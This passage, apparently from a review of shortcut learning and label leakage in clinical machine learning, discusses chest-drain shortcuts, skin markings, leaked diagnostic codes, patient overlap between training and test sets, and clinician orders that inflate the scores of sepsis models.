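The drain labels are another reason for caution, because those for the healthy NIH images came from a detector that Sourget and colleagues had trained, not from a person. They mark a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 healthy test images, or 46%, compared with 13% in Munich. The two hospitals treat different patients, but a difference this large suggests that the detector reports too many drains. It also misses some. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found a drain in three that the detector had marked as drain-free, although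 five images are too few to estimate an error rate. These errors can widen or narrow the gap. For example, if the model relies on drains, it can easily distinguish a healthy patient wrongly labelled as having a drain from a treated patient, which raises the score of the group with drains.

Testing a detector on the wrong patients can hide these mistakes. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector with 97.1% accuracy and 100% sensitivity on held-out images. The test images came from NEATX, a set of hand-made drain labels that covers only patients with a pneumothorax, so the figures do not measure how often the detector reports drains in healthy people.

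The share of treated patients in the NIH data is uncertain. If 80% of positives had a drain and every score used the same healthy images, scores of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without would average to 0.91, not the 0.87 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report. A share of about 60% would fit better, and the counts that Pedersen and colleagues give for their NIH test set come to 63%. This uncertainty doesn't cast doubt on the original gap between the two scores, which *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced using drain labels from a detector trained on labels from another hospital's radiology reports.

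Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a model on CheXpert images in which 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. Its AUROC was 0.995 on a test set where every sick patient had a drain and no healthy one did. On a test set with the reverse pattern, its AUROC fell to 0.226, so it ranked the healthy patient with a drain above the untreated sick one in about three pairs out of four. When the researchers rescaled its outputs separately for patients with and without drains, its AUROC was 0.73 on both sets, which shows that it had also learned something from the lungs themselves. This correction requires a person or another model to identify whether each new patient has a drain.

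A developer can also mark the location of the disease in the training images. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) compared two models on X-rays from the Munich hospital. One was trained with the collapsed lung's edge outlined in about half of the positive images, and it scored 0.767 for treated patients and 0.601 for untreated patients. The other, trained with outlines in every positive image, scored 0.892 and 0.831, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the second model was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few images from Munich.

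### Ink and rulers on skin

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they cut it out. If they photograph it after marking it, the ink shows that they found it suspicious. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tests how this ink affects a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles (107 harmless, 23 melanomas) with and without ink, then cropped the inked photos so that only the mole remained. They gave the detector all three sets.

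| Images | Melanomas found | Harmless moles cleared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107 moles. The moles were the same, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. Cropping reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than in the photos that never had ink, so it probably did more than hide the marks. For instance, the mole also fills more of a cropped picture.

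Rulers, or scale bars, can have a larger effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, pasted scale bars from six manufacturers onto images of 130 moles, again 107 harmless and 23 melanomas. Without a scale bar, the commercial detector Moleanalyzer-pro correctly classified 87.9% of the harmless moles as harmless. With four of the six bars, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means it classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. The other two bars made no significant difference, so a developer who tested only one of those would have missed the problem.

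The AUROC understates this kind of failure. It fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 with ink, and only two of the six scale bars lowered it significantly. A mark on every image can raise all the scores together and leave their order nearly unchanged. Many more harmless moles then pass the detector's fixed alarm threshold, even though it still ranks melanomas above them.

These experiments measure how strongly a detector responds to an added mark. How much marks inflated its score in earlier tests also depends on how many of the melanomas and how many of the harmless moles in those tests had them.

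### Callipers, text and side markers

Ultrasound operators often measure a finding by placing small crosses, called callipers, at its edges. If the machine saves the callipers in the image, they show that someone found a structure worth measuring and where it is. A model trained to find lumps on such images could learn to look for the crosses. If operators routinely measure the same structure in every patient, callipers are equally common among sick and healthy people and cannot predict the diagnosis, but they could still help a model locate or outline the structure.

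Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mention preliminary mammography results in which the text naming the view also seemed to act as a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists text and side markers among the known cues in medical images. Technicians use side markers for every patient, whatever the diagnosis, so the markers are informative only when their style or position differs between sources. This was the case with the COVID-19 images, where swapping two markers changed a model's answers.

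Pedersen and colleagues found such a case within one hospital, San Juan Hospital in Alicante, Spain, where images from one manufacturer's X-ray machines carry an "R" in the corner. In the test data, 78 of the 82 images with a pneumothorax came from the other manufacturer's machines, compared with 49% of the images without one. By the formula, the manufacturer alone gives an AUROC of 0.73. The researchers could not tell whether their classifier had used the "R" or a less visible trace of the machine. Its AUROC was higher overall (0.875) than for either manufacturer separately (0.801 and 0.852), as in the pooled pneumonia data. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few positive images, only four of them from the machines with the "R".

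### Hip fractures after balancing

Removing one mark at a time does not show how much all the cues contribute together. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues addressed this by changing the test set instead of the images. They trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 features of the hospital's process. From the images, the models identified the scanner model perfectly and predicted with an AUROC of 0.79 whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

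The hip fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. When the researchers balanced patient traits between the fracture and non-fracture groups in the test set, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also balanced hospital-process variables, it fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

This result applies to that model and not to hip X-rays in general. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe another hip-fracture model, trained on images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures and 90.0% of the subtle ones. They did not balance its test set in this way, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the model's performance came from the bone, though a network can certainly learn to see fractures.

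### Radiologists use context too

A radiologist who sees a drain can also legitimately infer that the patient has had a pneumothorax or something similar. A model's use of such context is comparable when the context is available at the time of use and needed for the task. On a follow-up X-ray, for example, a radiologist who sees a drain knows to check whether the lung has re-expanded. A model doing this job could reasonably use the drain too, provided that it then looks at the lung.

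However, radiologists can detect a pneumothorax without seeing a drain. Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 emergency department X-rays, none of which showed tubes or other foreign material. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719. The combined reading of three radiology residents scored 0.964, and the combined reading of residents from other specialties scored 0.837.

A model that uses clinical context can also mislead a doctor who already knows that context. Suppose that hip X-rays with urgent orders have three times the usual odds of showing a fracture, and that a model has learned to recognise them and triples the odds in its output. A doctor who knows that the order was urgent may then triple the odds again, reaching nine times the usual odds by counting the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues raise this problem, noting that if a model uses patient and process variables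 without anyone knowing, it is unclear how radiologists should combine its output with what they know about the patient. Similarly, when a doctor marks a mole with ink and wants a second opinion, a detector that responds to the ink partly repeats the doctor's own opinion.

Relying on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax defeats the purpose of a tool that sorts patients by urgency. Rueckel and colleagues found that X-rays showing a pneumothorax at a Munich hospital waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. A tool could save much of that time by moving urgent images to the front of the queue. If it relied on drains, it would move treated patients forward instead, and undiagnosed patients would wait longer.

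## Outcomes written into patient records

Patient records can contain the outcome a model is meant to predict. Staff keep adding to an electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on a patient, until after the patient has gone home or died. Researchers usually train models on the finished file, so the inputs can include information that nobody had when a prediction would have been useful.

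### One admission from start to finish

Ramadan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined patient who comes to hospital with abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis. The patient then goes into septic shock (a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection), and several days later their heart stops. The table follows this case, with invented times.

| Time | What happens | Diagnoses known to staff | Final codes |
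|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The patient arrives in pain | Unspecified abdominal pain | None |
| Hour 8 | A scan shows appendicitis | Appendicitis | None |
| Hour 60 | Blood pressure collapses | Appendicitis, septic shock | None |
| Day 5 | The heart stops and the patient dies | Appendicitis, septic shock, cardiac arrest | None |
| Afterwards | Coders read the signed notes | The same | Appendicitis, septic shock, cardiac arrest |

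Suppose a hospital wants a model that can estimate a patient's risk of death at hour 1 of the stay. The only diagnosis available then is abdominal pain, which most patients survive. If the developers train and test the model on the final codes, its inputs include "cardiac arrest", which nobody could have known at hour 1, so its score doesn't show how well it could predict death at that point. Some hospitals enter provisional codes during the stay, but research databases often keep only the final list.

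### Predicting death from billing codes

To measure how much final diagnostic codes reveal about the outcome, Ramadan and colleagues trained three common types of model to predict death in hospital from those codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database covering 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, and never put the same patient in both the training and test data. The AUROCs were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976. Published models that used records from the same hospital and many other inputs scored lower.

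In the simplest model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma had the largest odds ratio, 390, but its confidence interval ran from 29 to 5,284. Another model relied most on palliative care, followed by do-not-resuscitate status. These two codes can precede death, but staff often add them when they already expect the patient to die.

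The paper's abstract reports 8,573 deaths among 180,640 patients (4.7%), while its results section counts by admission and reports 8,417 deaths (2.0%). Repeat admissions explain the lower percentage but not the different number of deaths, since a patient can die in only one admission. The difference of 156 deaths is too small to matter for the main finding.

The researchers then checked how often other teams had used such codes. They reviewed studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with those cited most often per year, until they had 100 that built a prediction model. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnostic codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns that the codes are assigned after discharge.

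Ramadan and colleagues did not rebuild any of those 37 models without the codes, so their experiment shows that leaked codes are enough for a high score, but not how much they inflated any published score. A model that used the codes mainly to identify patients with long-standing diabetes may have gained little, because staff would have known about the diabetes on admission. The researchers suspect the practice is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which outsiders cannot check, but they have no direct evidence.

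### Why "use nothing from the future" is too simple

The usual advice to developers is the "no time machine" rule, under which a model may use only information from before the moment of prediction. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance and proposes that developers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. In their ordinary sense, these words refer to when and how often a model makes predictions, whether those predictions concern the future or the past, and which patients and decisions they are for.

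Whether a fact in a patient's record leaks the outcome can depend on when the model makes its prediction. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues built a model to predict which COVID-19 patients would go into intensive care. When they removed mechanical ventilation from its inputs, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 49% to 17%. Ventilation usually starts after a patient enters intensive care, so it cannot help predict the transfer beforehand. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome* describes a model that uses ventilation legitimately. The syndrome is a nerve disease that can paralyse the breathing muscles. The model makes its prediction at discharge, to help plan rehabilitation, and by then clinicians know whether the patient needed a ventilator.

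Training a model that updates its prediction every hour requires reconstructing the record as it stood at each hour. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, warn that this depends on reading timestamps correctly. For example, a record may list a blood test under 8:00, when a nurse drew the sample, although the result reached the system at 11:00. A model trained to use that result at 9:00 will not have it at that hour in practice. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the EHR stored each item. Albu and colleagues add that some very small leaks may do little harm, and that timing errors matter less for predictions made at the end of a stay, such as readmission.

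Later information can be acceptable when the task is retrospective. For example, a model that counts a hospital's sepsis cases from last year can use discharge codes.

In other cases the rule is not strict enough. It allows a sepsis model to use an order for antibiotics, which Lasko and colleagues count as a leak even if the order comes before the recorded diagnosis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) likewise separates late information from traces of clinical judgement. Developers can exclude late information by using only the record as it stood at the moment of prediction, but traces of clinical judgement can remain even when every timestamp is correct.

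### Predicting a disease from the tests that define it

Chronic kidney disease shows how a label's definition can leak into a model's inputs. Doctors diagnose it largely by estimating how fast the kidneys filter blood, usually from the level of a waste product called creatinine, and by measuring the protein albumin in urine. A model given these results can reconstruct the diagnosis by learning the cut-offs, much as the autism models reconstructed a questionnaire's scoring rule.

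Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies and found that 13 used creatinine as an input. They also experimented with three sets of inputs. The "clean" set left out leaking tests, the "proxy" set included measurements that closely track the defining tests, such as blood urea, and the "direct" set included the defining tests themselves. The table shows the accuracy of four models.

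| Model | Clean | Proxy | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 92.50% | 97.50% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| Stacked ensemble | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 97.50% | 97.50% | 98.75% |

In the direct tests, accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points. Every figure is a multiple of 1.25, which suggests a test set of 80 people, a fifth of a popular public dataset of 400. If so, the gains amount to between one and six more patients classified correctly. The clean models were already right more than 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

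Hossain and colleagues found a much larger gap when they compared published studies. The 14 they rated as having high leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.5%, against 80.2% for the five with low leakage. However, all eight studies that used the 400-person dataset are in the high-leakage group. If the clean models in the experiment also used that dataset, then high accuracy is easy to reach on it even without the defining tests, and part of the 15-point gap comes from the choice of data. The low-leakage group also includes a study that used urinary albumin, a defining test, because using such a test adds only two points to a study's score and the high-leakage rating starts at three.

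*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* notes that a model that uses the tests that define a disease can still be useful for sorting current patients automatically, but warns against treating a high score on that task as evidence of early prediction. Testing early prediction requires measuring people who do not yet have the disease and later checking who developed it.

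Some developers acknowledge that their model's inputs overlap with its outcome. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* describes a model for antenatal clinics in Tanzania whose inputs include blood pressure, although blood-pressure thresholds also define its outcome. The developers accept that the high score does not show that the model predicts future disease, and present it as a screening tool that might recognise raised blood pressure more reliably than a single check at a visit.

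### Drugs and diagnoses that give the answer away

A treatment can reveal a diagnosis that is missing from the record. The hypertension model mentioned earlier was meant to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year and had an AUROC of 0.870. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found that five of its six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and amlodipine. They suspect that the model was partly identifying people who already had the condition but had no diagnosis on file. According to UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, the model had 80 inputs and its developers reported that it was in use in Maine.

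The published score does not show how much the drugs contributed, and Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked the developers for a new AUROC without them. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* used a cleaner design. It started with 13,519 men who did not have high blood pressure and took the models' inputs from the start of the study. Later prescriptions of blood-pressure drugs served only to identify the 1,310 men who developed the condition over ten years. The models reached an AUROC of about 0.77. The two studies differ in population and time span, so the 0.10 gap between their AUROCs does not measure the effect of the leak.

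Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing suspect inputs in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used answers from 442,067 people in a national American health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, ten models, from simple regression to large pretrained networks, scored between 0.891 and 0.893. The researchers then removed two inputs: whether the person had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had had a chest CT scan. Every model's score fell by about 0.05, to between 0.840 and 0.844.

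The loss is larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare positive cases. It fell from about 0.42 to 0.26, where guessing would give 0.06. Removing previous stroke from the inputs as well lowered AUROC by only another 0.008. With just 15 items that people can report without a clinician, such as age, weight and smoking, the models still reached an AUROC of about 0.82.

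The choice of model made almost no difference at any stage. *Label leakage unmasked* reports a similar result for autism screening, where the scores of three model families were within 0.04 of one another once the models had only demographic information. In both cases, the available information seems to limit the score more than the choice of model does.

The cardiovascular study's title overstates its result, because the models kept most of their ability to rank people after the two inputs were removed. Whether angina counts as a leak also depends on the model's purpose. Angina can come before a heart attack, and a doctor would reasonably use it to judge a patient's future risk. But the survey recorded only whether people had ever had either condition, not which came first. If the aim is to find people with unrecognised heart disease, a previous diagnosis of heart disease already reveals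 the answer.

### The same patient in training and test data

A model can also score well by recognising patients whose records appear in both the training and test sets, as some did in the first version of CheXNet. It can learn what is distinctive about a patient and repeat that patient's label from training.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect in recordings of 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Each person had recorded a sustained vowel six or seven times. The model's AUROC for Parkinson's was 0.892 when the same person's recordings could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.780 when each person's recordings were kept in only one of them. The model also gave the smaller group of healthy people a different weight in the two tests, which may explain some of the drop.

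Their second comparison changed only how the data were split into training and test sets. The model predicted the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from 5,875 recordings of 42 patients. It explained about 10% of the variation in severity when the same patients appeared in both sets. When no patient appeared in both, it did slightly worse than predicting the average severity for everyone. A more flexible model did not make up the difference in either dataset.

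### Health values that work as a fingerprint

A model can still recognise patients after their names are removed. Even an arbitrary patient number can help if it reveals where the record came from. For example, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues point out that patients from the same cancer hospital may have similar numbers. Ordinary measurements can identify a patient much more precisely.

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, found this in a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients. Each X-ray came with 11 health values, including age, haemoglobin, blood cell counts and smoking status. The dataset contained only 9,821 distinct sets of values because its creators had assigned the same set to all of a patient's X-rays. Different patients shared just 152 of these sets, so the values nearly always identified one person.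 The eight disease labels were also identical across each patient's X-rays, even when the images came from admissions years apart.

To measure this effect, the researchers built a lookup table that involved no learning. For each test X-ray, it searched the development data for the same 11 values and returned the label it found, or "negative" if there was no match. Its average F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to finding every case, was 0.717, close to the 0.737 of the best trained models. Models that used the health values scored 0.930 on patients who also appeared in the development data but 0.322 on new patients, below the 0.335 that would have come from labeling every new patient positive for every disease.

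The split also changed which type of model scored highest. When X-rays were split at random, models that can memorise exact combinations of values scored up to 0.793, while logistic regression, which cannot do this easily, scored 0.313. When no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, logistic regression did slightly better than the others, though none of them did much better than calling everyone positive.

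Bui and colleagues found that each patient's labels came from the diagnostic codes of a single admission. Only 36% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, and 32% had labels from a later one, so an X-ray could be labeled as showing pneumonia that the patient caught years afterwards. When they gave each X-ray the labels of its own admission, the score of the models using health values fell from 0.791 to 0.421, even though some patients still appeared in both the training and test data.

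When the labels came instead from the radiologist's report on each image, mixing patients raised the score by only 0.021. The reports covered a somewhat different list of conditions, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that overlap inflates scores most when all of a patient's records share a label. This is also true of the Parkinson's voice data, where every recording of a person has the same diagnosis.

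Diagnostic codes can be useful inputs if they come from earlier admissions. When no patient appeared in both the training and test data and each X-ray was labelled from its own admission, the 11 health values gave an F2 of 0.294, about the same as predicting positive for everyone. A model that instead used the patient's age and diagnoses from previous admissions reached 0.439. Using these earlier codes assumes that they are final once an admission ends, but Ramadan and colleagues caution that hospitals may still edit them while settling the bill with insurers.

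## Clinicians' decisions as hidden predictors

When doctors suspect that a patient is getting worse, they order tests or start drugs. A model can use those orders without drawing on data recorded after the time of its prediction. The prediction may well be accurate, but if it depends on the orders, doctors learn only what they already suspect.

Orders are informative because staff know things that the rest of the record lacks. Albu and colleagues point out that nurses and doctors may learn things from talking to patients that never reach the structured data. A doctor who finds a patient pale and confused may order a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, and the order may be the only trace of what the doctor saw.

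### Test orders and test results

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well laboratory test orders and test results predict survival. They studied 272 types of test among 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of the tests (86%), having had the test was linked to whether a patient was alive three years later, whatever the result, even after adjusting for age, sex and race. For all but 22 of these 233 tests, patients who had the test were less likely to be alive. The exceptions included tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

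With so many patients, even a weak association is statistically significant. Of the patients who had a white blood cell count, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. These figures imply that about 48% of those who died and 33% of those who survived had the test. By the formula for a yes/no cue, knowing only whether a patient had the test gives an AUROC of about 0.58.

The time of a test can predict survival better than its result. Of patients who had a normal white cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with 93.0% surviving if it was low and 91.4% if it was high. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

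The main comparison was between how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test. Result, timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). Much of timing's advantage came from the gap between tests, since doctors repeat a test quickly when they are concerned. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the hour of the order and the value of the result were each the best single predictor for just over 100 of 248 tests.

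The timing of a test reflects more than a clinician's suspicion. Agniel and colleagues note that early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to come from patients already in hospital, which explains some, but not all, of the link between timing and survival. They deliberately kept their models simple, so the 68% does not measure how much timing contributes to a model with hundreds of inputs.

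Filling in missing test results does not fully hide from a model which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that, before making a prediction, estimates the results of tests the patient never had. Its developers acknowledge that information about doctors' test orders still partly reaches the model, and they ran control analyses to measure its contribution.

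### Predicting outcomes from hospital charges

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could do when given only records of what clinicians did, not what they found. The data were the charges for 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, with no test results, vital signs or notes. Even so, a reader could guess the diagnosis of one heart attack patient from the first-day charges, which include two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring.

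The researchers trained neural networks on charges from the first calendar day, together with basic facts such as age, insurance and whether the admission was an emergency. They compared the networks' AUROCs with those of published models trained on full records from two hospitals.

| Outcome | Charges and basic facts | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
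| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charge-based models had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, whereas the full-record models had 24 hours. But part of the charge-based models' score doesn't reflect clinical judgement, because the basic facts alone supplied most of the predictive signal. For deaths, using the full record raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.95. Given one patient who died and one who survived, this means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by more than half, from 11% to 5%.

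Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should score higher than theirs, and that its developers should show the improvement comes from data about the patient's body. Their experiment doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions.

The same action can also mean different things for different patients. A model trained on all admissions predicted the outcomes of heart attack patients less well than one trained only on those patients. The researchers suggest that doctors usually follow a standard course of care after making a diagnosis, and that departures from it are informative.

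### How treatment defines the sepsis label

Sepsis alerts have received the closest study, partly because clinicians' decisions enter them twice, in the inputs and in the label. Many researchers use a definition called Sepsis-3, which a computer can apply to hospital records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it in two steps:

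1. They counted an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and also gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first of them between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
2. They counted the patient as having sepsis if a standard score of organ function worsened by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

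A model whose inputs include culture orders and antibiotics therefore already has part of the definition of sepsis. The label also misses any patient who has sepsis but whom nobody cultures or treats with antibiotics, so a model's correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

The label may also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that warned three hours before the label would look early in a study but would be four hours behind these clinicians. Reading a case description is easier than noticing the same patient on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

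### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American EHR software company, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, using inputs that included antibiotics. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, the developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside evaluation published in 2021 found 0.63. The evaluation covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

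Epic and the evaluators of its sepsis prediction tool used different labels for sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the evaluators says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested how well the model predicted sepsis before staff had begun to act, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff had recognised sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

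| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis definition was met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis, which are useless as a warning. Most of the remaining accuracy disappeared once the researchers also left out predictions made after the first order. The AUROC was lowest, at 0.53, for predictions made before the blood culture order, and was 0.61 for those made before fluids.

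The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates how much Epic's model depends on orders, because earlier predictions are harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps less than half of the fall in Epic's model reflects the orders.

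Using each patient's highest score before the cut-off may also have lowered both models' measured performance. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition within five hours, whereas those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If their whole stay counted, they had far more chances to reach a high score, which could help to explain an AUROC below 0.5.

Suspicion can also begin before the first order, for instance when a worried nurse starts to measure blood pressure more often. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* therefore treats the first order as only an approximate marker of when clinicians recognized the problem. It also warns that a cut-off changes the mix of patients, so the difference between two AUROCs cannot measure the clinicians' contribution.

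### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using version 1, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, who tested version 2 at four American health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it at Tufts Medicine in the same state. The table gives AUROCs per hospital visit, using the Sepsis-3 definition for version 2 and a different definition for version 1.

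| Version | Hospitals | Dates of the data | Before sepsis | Before clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | University of Michigan | Oct 2018–Dec 2020 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2 | Four health systems | Aug 2023–Mar 2025 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 2 | Mass General Brigham | Mar–Aug 2024 | 0.89 | 0.75 (lactate orders) |
| 2 | Tufts Medicine | Aug–Oct 2024 | 0.86 | Not reported |

The results from the four health systems are good evidence that the new version does more than repeat clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same patients, the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site. However, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis definition in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable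 for them. At Michigan, that removed 30% of the sepsis cases. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, 13% to 26% of the alerts were correct.

At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC stayed the same when Dutta and colleagues left out predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. This is weak evidence that the model didn't rely on those orders, because the main analysis had probably excluded such predictions already. It dated each Sepsis-3 case from the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first.

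Lactate tests are not part of that definition, and excluding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. It also raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise when a larger share of the patients are ill, so the second analysis probably covered a sicker group, and the 0.14 fall in AUROC cannot be attributed entirely to lactate orders.

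The figures also depend on whether researchers score patients or predictions. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues first took one score for each patient, using the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they then checked, hour by hour, whether the model's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Unlike the other hospitals, Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for predictions over the same eight-hour horizon. The 0.62 is therefore more useful as evidence that the scoring method matters than as an estimate for every hospital.

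### When good treatment hides a danger

Clinicians' decisions can also change the outcome itself. The standard example, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, comes from a 1990s project that trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

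The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew these patients were at risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the model would have sent them home without the care that had kept them alive. The project also had a more accurate neural network, but the team decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same rule and others like it that nobody could see.

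Checking timestamps would not have revealed this fault, since doctors know about a patient's asthma on arrival. Testing the model at another hospital would not have revealed it either if doctors there also treated asthma patients intensively. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* classes such cases as a causal problem, not leakage. The model correctly predicts what happens under existing care, but it is a mistake for a hospital to use that prediction to decide who needs the care. Researchers need a study designed to compare treatments to learn what would happen without the treatment.

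### When staff wait for the alert

A model that depends on clinicians' actions can become less accurate once they rely on it. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without, and its model gives an alert whenever a doctor orders an early blood culture. Doctors order one for 80 of the patients with sepsis and 90 of the others. The AUROC is ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.1) = 0.85, and 80 of the 170 alerts are correct.

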